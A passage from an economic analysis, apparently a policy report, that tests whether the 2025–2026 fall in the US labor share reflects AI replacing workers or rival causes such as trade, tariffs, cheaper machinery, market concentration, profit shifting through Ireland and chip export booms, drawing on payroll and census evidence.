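| Labor share | Usually rises | Falls | Rises | Record low, down 1.2 points over the year |
| Profits | Fall sharply | Rebound | Grow slowly | Up 18.7 percent per unit over the year |

The US figures match an early recovery in every row, though the expansion began in 2020. If the labor share keeps falling while hiring stays weak and profits stay high, the ordinary business cycle will become a poor explanation. A lower labor share at each successive peak would be further evidence against it, because comparing peaks removes most of the cycle's effect.

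The 2026 figures do not yet rule out a delayed effect of the pandemic. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, attributes part of the recent productivity growth to companies that hired too many people after the pandemic and then held back on hiring. Hiring could pick up once these companies finish adjusting. Daco also credits a decade of older automation and investment, which is neither cyclical nor the result of recent AI.

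The labor share did not rebound in the expansions after 2001 and 2008, long before companies used generative AI. A missing rebound is therefore evidence of a lasting change, but not of its cause.

Another recession would be a clearer test, because profits normally fall much more than output in a downturn. If payrolls shrank while profits held up, the business cycle could not explain the result. The labor share alone would be a weaker guide, since it fell sharply around the 2008 recession.

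## Ruling out trade, profit shifting and market concentration

The US labor share was falling long before generative AI existed, and part of the decline remains after economists correct for accounting changes. Something other than AI must have caused that part and may still be lowering the share. Economists have blamed imports, cheaper machinery, and the growth of large companies that spend little of their income on pay. Profit shifting and export booms can also move the same statistics without changing how anyone works.

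### Imports and offshoring

A company that moves its labor-intensive work abroad keeps the parts that need fewer people. Suppose a clothing company adds $100 of value in the US, $60 from sewing and $40 from design. It pays $45 to the people who sew and $20 to the designers, so its labor share is 65 percent. If it buys the sewing from Vietnam instead, only the design work remains, and the labor share falls to 50 percent even though the designers' work and pay have not changed.

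Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin looked for a link between imports and the payroll share, which is employees' compensation divided by value added, in 59 US industries. They measured each industry's import exposure, or how much more it would have to produce if the country made all its imports itself. Between 1993 and 2010, exposure rose by about 3.8 percentage points on average. Each extra point went with a 0.87-point fall in the industry's payroll share. Multiplying the two numbers gives 3.3 points, out of a total fall in the payroll share of 3.9 points over about 25 years.

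The link to import exposure held when Elsby and colleagues added equipment prices and union membership to the calculation. The apparent effect of weaker unions disappeared, because the industries where unions shrank most also faced the most new imports. But import exposure explained only 22 percent of the differences between industries, and the researchers warn that the result does not show cause and effect. For example, an industry might start importing more because its labor costs are high.

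Later studies disagree about the effect of trade. In a 2018 study, vom Lehn tried to isolate it by using China's exports to other rich countries, which American employers do not control, and still found that imports lowered the labor share. Autor, Dorn and colleagues, in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), found that factories facing more Chinese competition cut jobs, but their labor share did not fall more than that of other factories. The labor share also fell in retail, wholesale and utilities, which face little foreign competition. Abdih and Danninger of the International Monetary Fund compared several causes across US industries and ranked the automation of routine tasks first and trade second.

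International evidence also counts against a simple trade explanation. If rich countries were sending labor-intensive work to poor ones, the labor share should have risen there, but Karabarbounis notes that it fell in many poor countries too. Elsby and colleagues suggest that this could still fit a trade explanation, because sewing or assembly may be labor-intensive by American standards but less so than the work it replaces in China.

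Imports probably caused some of the decline, mostly in manufacturing. A fall caused by AI should also appear in industries that trade little. Office work is harder to judge, because software can often do the same jobs that people can do on a computer in another country. A company that moves its programming to India and one that gives it to AI would both have a smaller US payroll, but US imports of business services would rise only in the first case.

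### What tariffs reveal

The sharp rise in US tariffs in 2025 provides a rough test of whether imports were pushing down the labor share. If they were, the tariffs should have slowed the fall. Instead, the BLS labor share dropped from 55.3 percent at the start of 2025 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times.

Tariff revenue also lowers the measured labor share. In the eight months to May 2026 it was $108 billion higher than a year earlier, or about $160 billion at an annual rate. That could explain about 0.4 points of the 2.5-point fall in the labor share. The true effect is probably smaller, because companies that did not raise prices paid the tariffs out of profit, which leaves total output unchanged.

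The labor share's continued fall under the tariffs makes imports a somewhat less likely cause of the 2025 and 2026 decline, but it does not rule them out. Companies need years to build factories at home, and many of the tariffs lasted only until the Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling. Tariffs can also reduce the labor share by making imported parts more expensive. Castro Vincenzi and Kleinman studied an earlier rise in raw material prices and found that US industries with an average increase in the price of imported materials lost 6.2 points of labor share relative to industries with no increase.

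The $145 billion in tariff refunds could also distort profit figures. Analysts should check how statisticians recorded the refunds before treating the 2026 jump in profits as a change in how companies operate.

### Cheaper machinery

*The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2013) attributes about half of the worldwide fall in labor's share of income to cheaper investment goods, especially computers. The price of investment goods fell by about 25 percent relative to other goods, and companies responded by using more machines and fewer workers.

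Whether this lowers the labor share depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly companies respond to a change in relative costs. An elasticity of 1.25 means that when capital becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, companies use 1.25 percent more capital per worker. Total spending on capital then rises relative to pay. If the elasticity is below 1, companies buy more machines but spend less on them in total, and the labor share rises. The standard formula is:

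capital income ÷ labor income = constant × (cost of capital ÷ wage)^(1 − elasticity)

In an economy with a labor share of 60 percent, a 25 percent fall in the cost of capital relative to wages would have these effects:

| Elasticity of substitution | Labor share afterward, percent |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | 62.4 |
| 1.00 | 60.0 |
| 1.25 | 58.3 |

In *Trends in Factor Shares*, a summary of their research, Karabarbounis and Neiman put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at 1.25. They compared countries and industries over several decades and found that labor shares fell most where investment goods became cheapest. Most other studies put the elasticity below 1, in which case cheaper machinery would raise the labor share.

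Karabarbounis replies that those studies often look at single companies, while the whole economy can respond more strongly. For example, if one company uses only workers and another uses only machines, neither can swap one for the other. But when machines get cheaper, customers move to the second company, and the industry's labor share falls.

*The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (Grossman and Oberfield, 2022) raises further objections to the idea that cheaper machinery lowered the labor share. Machinery also became cheaper between the 1950s and the 1970s, though more slowly, and the labor share was stable. When Glover and Short changed the selection of data or accounted for interest rates, the link between machinery prices and the labor share disappeared. Elsby and colleagues found no support for the idea in US industries either. In the three industries where equipment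 prices fell most, the payroll share fell only slightly or rose.

The substitution of capital for labor is the hardest cause to separate from AI, because AI is one form of it. An analyst can still check whether the fall in labor's share of income follows spending on equipment in general, as it would if older forms of automation were responsible, or appears mainly where companies use AI. The distinction matters less for a budget than for a forecast, because a shift of income from wages to profit costs the treasury the same amount whether the machine is a robot or a language model.

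### Large companies with small payrolls

An industry's labor share can fall even if it stays the same at every company. Suppose two companies each produce half of an industry's output, one with a labor share of 70 percent and the other with 50 percent, for an average of 60 percent. If the second company grows to 70 percent of the industry's output, the average falls to 56 percent.

Autor and colleagues call companies like the second one superstar firms. They are more productive than their rivals and charge a larger markup over cost, so pay takes up a smaller share of their income. Technology or tougher competition can help them win customers from less efficient companies. Autor and colleagues used US census records to divide the fall in manufacturing's labor share between 1982 and 2012 into four parts.

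| Source of change, percentage points | Wages only | Wages and benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Change at the average surviving company | −2.9 | −0.2 |
| Production moving between surviving companies | −13.2 | −18.7 |
| Companies that closed | −5.1 | −5.5 |
| New companies | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Total | −16.1 | −18.5 |

Once benefits are included, the average surviving company's labor share barely changed, and the shift of production between companies accounts for the entire decline in labor share. Outside manufacturing, Autor and colleagues used payroll divided by sales because the census does not record value added there. In all six sectors they studied, the labor share fell more in industries where the largest companies gained market share. The link was almost twice as strong in high-tech industries.

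Kehrig and Vincent (2021) read similar data differently. They followed US factories from 1967 to 2012 and found that companies' labor shares fell as the companies grew, rather than simply being low from the start. In the two-company example, the second company's labor share might drop from 50 to 45 percent as it expands, which would lower the average to 52.5 percent instead of 56.

The two findings are compatible because the second row of the table includes both growth by companies that already had low labor shares and falling labor shares at companies that were growing. The first row gives every company equal weight, so a few large companies in an industry of thousands could automate heavily without changing that row much.

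If a handful of large companies adopt AI, cut their payrolls and take customers from their rivals, the resulting fall in the labor share will look like production moving between companies. That pattern therefore doesn't rule out a role for AI. Analysts can check whether the growing companies' own labor shares fell. If they stayed the same, market concentration is the better explanation.

The economic census, which could show whether market concentration explains the decline in the labor share, takes place only every five years. Liberty Street Economics has already found that the decline since 2019 came from within industries, but this does not settle the question, because market share can shift between companies in the same industry.

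Technology can also cause concentration. Lashkari and colleagues found in French data that cheaper computers helped large companies grow, because large companies use more of them. This growth pushed the overall labor share down, but labor's share rose within individual companies, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

### Why the explanations add up to too much

Grossman and Oberfield reviewed this literature and found that the explanations together account for three or four times the actual decline. Four of the estimates are enough to show this.

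| Explanation | Decline it is meant to explain | Part explained, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | US payroll share, about 25 years to 2012 | 85 |
| Cheaper investment goods | World labor share since about 1980 | 50 |
| Production moving between companies | US manufacturing, wages only, 1982 to 2012 | 82 |
| An aging workforce | US labor share since 1980 | 59 |
| Sum | | 276 |

The last estimate comes from Glover and Short, who argue that older workers change jobs less often and so have less bargaining power over pay. The four studies cover different places and periods, so the sum of their estimates has no precise meaning, but the estimates can't all be right.

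Grossman and Oberfield suggest two reasons why published explanations for the fall in the labor share may add up to more than the actual fall. First, many studies measure parts of the same causal process. Cheaper computers might lead companies to replace workers, help large companies grow and make it easier to manage suppliers abroad, and three studies would each count one of these effects as a separate cause. Second, economists may have been more likely to pursue and publish explanations for a fall than to study forces that raised the labor share.

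They also warn against adding up comparisons between industries. Suppose software lets one warehouse company handle the same goods with a tenth fewer workers. The company is too small to affect wages, so its labor share falls. If every industry makes the same gain, companies compete for workers, and wages may rise until the labor share is back where it started. Comparing industries shows which ones lost more labor share than others, but it misses any wage change that affects them all.

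The estimates for trade, machinery and concentration add up to more than the total, so an analyst can't subtract them and attribute what is left to AI. It is more reliable to look for patterns that only one cause would produce.

Grossman and Oberfield doubted that the labor share would keep falling. When one input becomes expensive, companies look for ways to use less of it, and when skills pay well, people stay in school longer. But these responses are slow, and a government could lose revenue for a decade before they had much effect.

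### Ireland

Ireland shows how far revenue can move away from domestic labor without automation. Its corporate tax receipts rose by 17 percent in 2025 to almost €33 billion (NewsIreland.EU, *Irish corporate tax income surges 17 percent*, 2026). Total tax revenue was €137 billion, more than double its level a decade earlier (The Irish Times, *State’s total tax revenue has doubled since 2015*, 2026). Corporate tax therefore supplied about 24 percent of the total, twice the OECD average for 2023. *Ireland’s corporate tax cake gets bigger* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that by September 2026 corporate tax was close to overtaking income tax as the largest source of revenue, and that receipts for the year would exceed the official projection of €35.3 billion by a wide margin.

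Most of Ireland's corporate tax comes from a few foreign companies. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council (2026), the state's independent budget watchdog, calculates that the ten largest corporate groups paid 59 percent of corporate tax in 2024, up from 32 percent in 2008. Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid about €13 billion, or 46 percent, according to The Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (2026). If the three American companies paid the same share in 2025, they provided about 11 percent of all Irish tax revenue.

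Multinationals employ many people in Ireland, but part of their profit there comes from patents they have moved into the country. Suppose an economy produces 1,000 a year, and a foreign company moves in patents that bring in another 400 a year and need no local workers. The company deducts 100 for the patents' depreciation, pays 12.5 percent tax on the remaining 300, and sends the rest to its owners abroad. Recorded output rises to 1,400 and tax revenue rises by 37.5, with no increase in employment.

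| | Size of the economy | Labor share, percent | Receipts, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patents arrive | 1,000 | 60.0 | 24.0 |
| Afterward, using GDP | 1,400 | 42.9 | 19.8 |
| Afterward, using national income | 1,137.5 | 52.7 | 24.4 |
| Afterward, using modified national income | 1,037.5 | 57.8 | 26.7 |

Receipts rise from 240 to 277.5 but fall relative to GDP, which grows faster. National income leaves out the profits that go to foreign owners. Modified national income, or GNI*, also removes the patents' depreciation and some other income that has little effect on the domestic economy. Measured against GNI*, the labor share has fallen by only 2.2 points and the government is better off.

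GNI* corrects the size of the economy but leaves the windfall in the receipts. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council therefore also removes "excess corporation tax", roughly the part that domestic activity can't explain. In its June 2026 assessment, the council used the Department of Finance's projections of this windfall. Without the excess, Ireland would have had a deficit of 1.9 percent of GNI* in 2024 and 2.2 percent in 2025, according to the council's *Supporting items Fiscal Assessment Report November 2025* (2025). For 2026 the council projected 3.8 percent, above the European Union's limit of 3 percent.

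Even this corrected series is hard to interpret, because tax law and payment dates changed in the same period. Large multinationals have owed a minimum rate of 15 percent since 2024, instead of Ireland's usual 12.5, but did not have to pay the difference until the middle of 2026. The Irish Times reported in June 2025 that the council expected the higher rate to add €3 billion to receipts in 2026 and €2 billion in 2027. Subtracting €3 billion from the €35.3 billion projection leaves slightly less than Ireland collected in 2025, so the new rate could account for all the projected growth.

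Monthly figures are even harder to interpret. *Corporation tax receipts jump to €4.9bn in September as multinationals pay early* (McNally, 2026) reports that the Department of Finance lowered its near-term forecast because companies had brought payments forward. Two months later the state collected a record €10.8 billion in corporate tax. The Irish Times (2026), in *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through*, links the record to strong earnings at technology companies as well as the new top-up rate.

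Ireland has had a real revenue-mix shift, since a larger share of its revenue now comes from corporate profits. Its apparent base shift mostly reflects where companies record their income. Income tax also grew strongly over the decade, which would be unlikely if machines were replacing Irish workers. Ireland is still a useful case for people who worry about states that stop depending on their citizens, because decisions by a few American companies now affect its budget more than most of its voters do. But income tax remains its largest source of revenue, so the state can't yet neglect its workers.

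### Profit shifting and the US labor share

Profit shifting raises the measured labor share in the country that loses the profits. When an American company books income in Dublin instead of California, measured US output is smaller, so labor's share of it is larger. If companies moved those profits home, the measured US labor share would fall even though nothing had changed for workers.

Moving profits back to the United States could lower the compensation share of gross domestic income (GDI) only modestly. At a tax rate of 12.5 percent, the €13 billion in tax that Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid in 2024 implies about €104 billion of taxable profit. If they had booked all of it in the United States, the compensation share would have been about 0.2 points lower. Companies would have to move more than $600 billion of profit a year to the United States to lower the share by a full point.

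Analysts can check for profit shifting by comparing American companies' domestic profits with those of their foreign subsidiaries, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis reports separately. If domestic profits rise while foreign profits fall by a similar amount, companies are probably moving income between countries. If their combined profits rise, the increase is real. Ireland's record receipts in November 2026 suggest that American companies had not moved much profit out of Ireland, so profit shifting probably doesn't explain the latest fall in the US labor share.

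For now, Ireland gains from foreign ownership because it taxes the foreign owners' profits, whereas the same kind of ownership widens deficits in the model of Bastani and colleagues.

### AI as an export boom

AI can also raise a country's profits through equipment sales. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's memory chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced processors that AI systems use. Chip orders for data centers abroad can raise these companies' profits and their governments' corporate tax receipts even if AI replaces no Korean or Taiwanese workers.

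The usual ratios can't distinguish such a boom from automation. Suppose chip exports add 100 to the invented economy, with 20 going to workers and 80 to profit. In a second case, exports do not change, but automation moves 36 from workers to owners. Effective tax rates remain 30 percent on labor and 15 percent on capital.

| Case | Output | Labor income | Capital income | Labor share, percent | Receipts | Receipts, percent of output | Labor taxes, percent of receipts |
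|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 60.0 | 240.0 | 24.0 | 75.0 |
| Chip export boom | 1,100 | 620 | 480 | 56.4 | 258.0 | 23.5 | 72.1 |
| Automation at home | 1,000 | 564 | 436 | 56.4 | 234.6 | 23.5 | 72.1 |

All three ratios are identical in the last two rows, and the labor share falls by more than the 3-point threshold in both. But workers' earnings and government revenue rise in the export boom and fall under automation. The labor share outside the chip industry also differs, staying at 60 percent in the export boom and falling when other companies automate.

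The timing of tax payments can hide the boom's start and end. Companies in both countries settle each year's tax the following spring, so much of what the governments collect in 2026 depends on 2025 profits. Chip prices also rise and fall sharply, and a single bad year can wipe out a manufacturer's taxable profit. A higher corporate share of revenue is evidence of a lasting shift in the revenue mix only if it persists after chip prices fall.

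One purchase of AI equipment can lower the labor share in two countries. When an American company buys Korean memory chips, the sale adds to profits in South Korea, and the chips' depreciation later takes up a larger share of US income. An analyst could mistake these declines for evidence that AI was replacing workers in both countries.

American companies that sell AI services abroad can also lower the US labor share, because US output rises faster than US pay if they book the profits at home. Analysts should compare the growth of AI companies' profits with their foreign sales before blaming a fall in the labor share on job losses at home.

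### Tests for rival causes

These tests are most useful together because no single cause would produce the same result on all of them. The tariff and profit tests use quarterly data, but the comparison of companies may take years, so it can only confirm an earlier warning.

| Test | Result if the rival cause is responsible | Result if domestic automation is responsible | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
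| Compare traded and non-traded industries | Imports: the labor share falls mainly where foreign competition is strong | It also falls in industries that trade little | Autor and colleagues found falls in both before 2012 |
| Follow the labor share as tariffs rise | Imports: the fall slows or reverses | The fall continues | It continued into 2026, but the tariffs were recent and courts overturned many of them |
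| Compare changes within and between companies | Concentration: companies with low labor shares grow, and their own shares hold steady | Growing companies' own labor shares fall | Most of the fall in manufacturing up to 2012 came from growing companies, but studies disagree on whether their own shares fell |
| Compare profits by where companies book them | Profit shifting: domestic profits rise as foreign profits fall | Domestic profits rise without a matching fall abroad | Record Irish receipts in late 2026 make a large move of profits to the US unlikely |
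| Remove the exporting industry | Export boom: the labor share elsewhere holds steady | The labor share falls elsewhere too | In the US, total hours and real hourly pay were still rising slightly in late 2026, which fits either cause |
| Compare the fall with spending on equipment | Cheaper machinery: the labor share falls most where equipment prices fall most | It falls most where companies use AI | Karabarbounis and Neiman found the equipment pattern across countries, but Elsby and colleagues did not find it across US industries |

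## Signs that would point to AI

AI can lower labor's share of income in three ways. Companies can use it to do work people used to do (replacement). Building data centers can draw investment away from other industries and leave the economy with equipment that wears out quickly (the building boom). And the few companies that sell AI can earn very large profits (seller profits). All three can happen at once, but they produce different evidence and call for different fiscal responses.

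| Route | Jobs | Where the labor share falls | Other traces | Fiscal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Hours fall in the work that AI takes over | In industries that use AI | Output holds up | A permanent move from taxes on pay toward taxes on profit or consumption |
| Building boom | Data centers employ few people, and other industries may hire less | Across the economy | Investment and equipment imports rise, and deductions reduce corporate tax | A review of investment deductions |
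| Seller profits | Little change at the sellers | In the industries that sell AI | A few companies' profits, foreign sales and share prices rise | Taxes on those profits, but no permanent spending that depends on them |

When AI replaces workers, the tax change needs to be permanent because a company that has automated a task rarely gives it back to people. Much of the corporate tax lost to the building boom returns once companies use up their early deductions. AI sellers' profits are the least dependable of the three because competition could push the price of AI down to the cost of running it. A country may experience one of these effects without the others. Portugal, for example, could lose clerical jobs to American software without hosting a data center or an AI company.

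### What replacement predicts

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the standard model of replacement, which treats production as a long list of tasks. Machines can do some of them and only people can do the rest. In the version that Bastani and colleagues use for their budget estimates, companies spend the same amount on every task. If machines do a fraction A of the tasks, workers receive the remaining spending:

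labor share = 1 − A

Suppose an insurance company spends $10 on each of ten tasks and people do six of them. Its labor share is 60 percent. If AI takes over one of those six, the labor share falls to 50 percent.

The model also gives the number of hours worked:

hours = (1 − A) × value of output ÷ hourly compensation

If pay and the value of output stay the same, the insurer's hours fall by a sixth. Economists call this the displacement effect, and a productivity effect works against it. If AI does the task for 20 percent less, the insurer's total costs fall by about 2 percent, and lower prices attract customers. But the insurer would need a fifth more revenue to restore those hours. Customers would have to buy about 9 percent more for every 1 percent cut in price, far more than most do. Hours in an automating industry should therefore fall, unless the industry also invents new tasks for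 people.

The model implies four signs of replacement:

- The labor share falls within industries, not because output moves between them.
- It falls most where AI can do much of the work and companies actually use it.
- The fall begins after companies adopt AI.
- Output holds up while hours fall.

The last sign applies to industries, not to the whole economy. In Bastani and colleagues' main scenario, everyone whose task disappears finds other work, and wages rise. In *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling labor share accounted for 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They argue that further automation would raise wages in all twelve rich countries they studied. Rising pay is therefore weak evidence against replacement. But their proof assumes competitive markets, so it doesn't cover a case in which a few AI companies charge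 monopoly prices.

Most companies rent AI from another industry instead of owning it, which makes the within-industry sign less clear. Suppose a law firm earns 100 and pays its workers 60. It replaces workers who earned 10 with an AI service that costs 8, and the AI company pays 1 of that 8 to its own staff.

| | Value added | Pay | Labor share, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm before | 100 | 60 | 60.0 |
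| Law firm afterward | 92 | 50 | 54.3 |
| AI company | 8 | 1 | 12.5 |
| Both afterward | 100 | 51 | 51.0 |

The overall labor share falls by 9 points, but the law firm's share falls by only 5.7. More than a third of the overall decline looks like output moving to an industry with a small payroll. Liberty Street Economics found almost no such movement between 2019 and 2024, which suggests that payments for AI had not yet shifted much income between industries. Labor shares were also falling within industries before generative AI, so these declines alone cannot show that AI is the cause.

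### Exposure and adoption

An AI exposure score estimates how much of the work in an occupation, industry or company AI could do. The most widely used scores come from Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate the tasks listed for each occupation in a US government database. The AI company Anthropic publishes a different measure, based on what people ask its Claude models to do. This measure separates automation, in which the AI does the task, from requests in which a person works with the AI.

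Adoption measures actual use of AI rather than its potential use, or exposure. The Census Bureau regularly surveys businesses about their use of AI. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) cites the results for November 2025 to January 2026, when 18 percent of firms, employing 32 percent of workers, used AI. In December 2026, Fortune reported Census figures showing that a quarter of businesses used AI, including more than 60 percent of those in computing and publishing.

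Compensation's share of gross domestic income (GDI) fell by 2.1 points between 2022 and the third quarter of 2026. AI replacing workers could explain part of that decline, but probably not all of it. Firms that use AI employ 32 percent of workers, so the labor share at those firms would have had to fall by an average of 6.6 points to account for the whole decline. The required fall would be smaller if these firms produce more per worker than others, but it would still be large for companies that had only recently begun using AI.

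### Comparing exposed and unexposed groups

To test for replacement, an analyst compares how a group with high exposure changed with how a similar group with low exposure changed over the same period:

estimated effect = change in exposed group − change in unexposed group

If the labor share falls from 60 to 55 percent in exposed industries and from 60 to 58 percent in the others, the estimated effect is −3 points. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. The analyst then repeats the calculation for the years before adoption. If the gap was already widening by a point a year, three more points in three years would only continue that trend.

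Acemoglu and Restrepo used this kind of comparison to study industrial robots in local labor markets. According to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), they found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent.

Several things can break the test when an analyst applies it to AI:

- Exposed jobs differ in other ways. They are mostly office jobs that need a college degree and that people can do from home. A Brookings review of the research describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT. They think that rising interest rates fit the timing better.
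- The relabeling of owners' pay as profit is most common in fields such as finance and professional services, where AI can do much of the office work, so it can look like automation.
- The starting date is uncertain. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found that employers needed less labor for tasks more exposed to AI and machine learning between 2010 and 2023. A "before" period that ends in 2022 therefore already contains some AI.
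- Companies choose whether to adopt. A growing company may buy AI because it is growing, which would make AI appear to create jobs.
- Workers move between groups. If ten people leave a group of 100 exposed workers for a group of 100 unexposed ones, the gap between the groups is 20 workers, though nobody has lost a job.
- The subtraction also removes any effect of AI on the whole economy. If AI slows wage growth for everyone, the estimated effect is zero.

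### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI is replacing workers comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. The study follows the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorts occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI.

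Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. That left young workers' employment in the exposed jobs 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15 percent below in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample grew by about 6 percent.

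The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. A budget office that relies on unemployment insurance claims would miss much of it, because people who have never had a job usually cannot claim. The decline in hiring would instead show up as slow growth in withheld taxes.

Employment changes also differed by type of AI use. In occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, employment of the youngest workers fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) of automation. The effect shrinks with age and nearly disappears above 40. Employment was flat or rose in occupations where people mostly use Claude alongside their own work. High interest rates or remote work probably would not produce that pattern. The decline was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most, which fits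 the adoption sign.

Education is the most serious alternative explanation. The next table compares the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms in the data since 2018.

| Differences between occupations that the estimate accounts for | Employment gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 |
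| All three | −8, not statistically significant |

Accounting for education halves the gap, which could mean that something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, hurt young graduates. But AI may be best at the knowledge that colleges teach, in which case accounting for education removes part of AI's effect. The true effect probably lies between 9 and 18 points.

The exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020. They have lost about 30 points since, so about 17 points of the fall go beyond reversing that gain. The ADP sample may also overstate the national trend. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13 points in ADP's data and only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gaps were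 23 and 21 points.

Government records support the direction of the finding. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares combinations of industry and state. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the most AI-exposed fifth over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release and was stable in less exposed industries. Some of the trends shifted earlier, around the start of the pandemic, and interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the decline.

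These losses are still too small to matter much to a budget. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups. A 21-point gap in that 57 percent equals at most 1.2 percent of all jobs. Young workers earn less than average, so the missing pay is probably below 1 percent of compensation, or half a point of GDI, and this is an upper limit because some of these people found other work. Young workers' jobs can therefore show where replacement is starting, but they cannot explain most of the fall in the labor share.

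ADP employment figures are a useful indicator because they arrive quickly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes a dashboard with updated figures by age and exposure to AI.

### Why other studies find little effect

Studies of the whole workforce mostly find no disruption. The Yale Budget Lab tracked the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the occupations most at risk should shrink. A Brookings article about the study reports that the labor market was broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the change began before AI use spread (*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, beSpacific, 2025). Neither exposure to AI nor actual use of it had any visible link to employment or unemployment. In 2026, the Lab still found only a modest effect (*U.S. labor market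 sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, Traders Union).

SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and that AI may be part of the reason.

The Lab's results are compatible with the ADP study. A loss of 1 percent of jobs, all among the young, would barely change the occupational mix, and people who are slow to find a first job are a small part of the unemployed. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) examines movements between jobs instead of totals. Since the arrival of large language models, the rates at which exposed workers find and switch jobs have fallen more than those of other workers. The gains in hours and pay previously associated with AI have also weakened markedly.

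Studies of adoption are less conclusive. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) compares the same occupations across industries that use AI to different degrees. Labor demand was weaker where adoption was higher across broad sectors, but the link disappeared across 198 detailed industries. Sectors that adopt AI also use more digital technology of every kind, so the broad comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of other technology. A link that appears only across broad sectors is therefore unproven.

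### Evidence on the labor share itself

Few studies test whether AI lowers the labor share, which matters more to a treasury than the number of jobs. Christos Makridis and Andrew Johnston ran the most direct test, using records covering over 95 percent of US employers from 2017 to 2024. They compared the same industry across states. The oil industry in Texas, for example, employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers than Oklahoma's, so AI could affect it differently.

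In an article for ProMarket, Makridis and Johnston report that by 2024 a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised output by about 10 percent, employment by 3.9 percent and total pay by 4.8 percent. With a starting labor share of 60 percent:

new labor share = 60 × 1.048 ÷ 1.10 = 57.2 percent

The article describes the drop in labor's share as five percentage points, but its figures imply a fall of about 3 points, or 5 percent of the share. Workers received about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. The estimate is sensitive to the output figure. Johnston and Makridis put the output gain at 7 percent in the abstract of their working paper, which would lower the labor share by only 1.2 points with the same pay gain.

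This result is only a partial sign of replacement, because hours probably rose along with employment. Employment grew where AI requires human involvement, but where AI can work alone, employment did not change significantly and total pay fell slightly. Labor's share of income can evidently decline while an industry is hiring, so a government that waits for layoffs could miss a real shift in its tax base.

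The timing of the effect is its main weakness. It starts in 2021, when Makridis and Johnston say companies were already using early tools such as GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. But few companies had these tools in 2021, and output could hardly have responded so quickly. The industries exposed to AI were also the ones that could keep working from home during the pandemic, which is at least as likely to explain the early gains.

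Richard Audoly, who worked on the Liberty Street study, told S&P Global that the labor share seemed to be falling across all industries. This counts against AI replacing workers as the main cause, because replacement should reduce the share much more in exposed industries like insurance than in restaurants.

Gregory Daco of EY-Parthenon argues that the productivity gains behind the low labor share largely predate AI. He told Roytburg that AI had so far only concentrated income further, and that he expected the labor share to keep falling if a small group of firms keeps capturing the gains. Profit margins had reached a record 14.9 percent of GDP. Daco compared this with earlier booms, in which large companies profited first. In the 1990s, cheaper software then spread through the economy and wages followed, but this may not happen with AI.

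The timing supports Daco's view for the earlier part of the decline. Compensation's share of GDI fell by 1.3 points in 2022, when hardly any companies used generative AI. The timing supports it less for the latest part, because the share fell another 1.3 points between 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, as adoption was spreading. Rising prices explain much of that recent drop, though Daco spoke before productivity jumped in the third quarter.

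Total factor productivity, which measures output after accounting for both hours and equipment, also seems to support Daco. Its growth slowed from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, so companies were producing more per hour mainly because they had spent more on capital. But slow growth in this measure is weak evidence against replacement, because automation that saves little money can still move a lot of income from workers to owners. In the insurance example, the labor share fell by 10 points while costs fell by only about 2 percent.

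### The building boom as a cause

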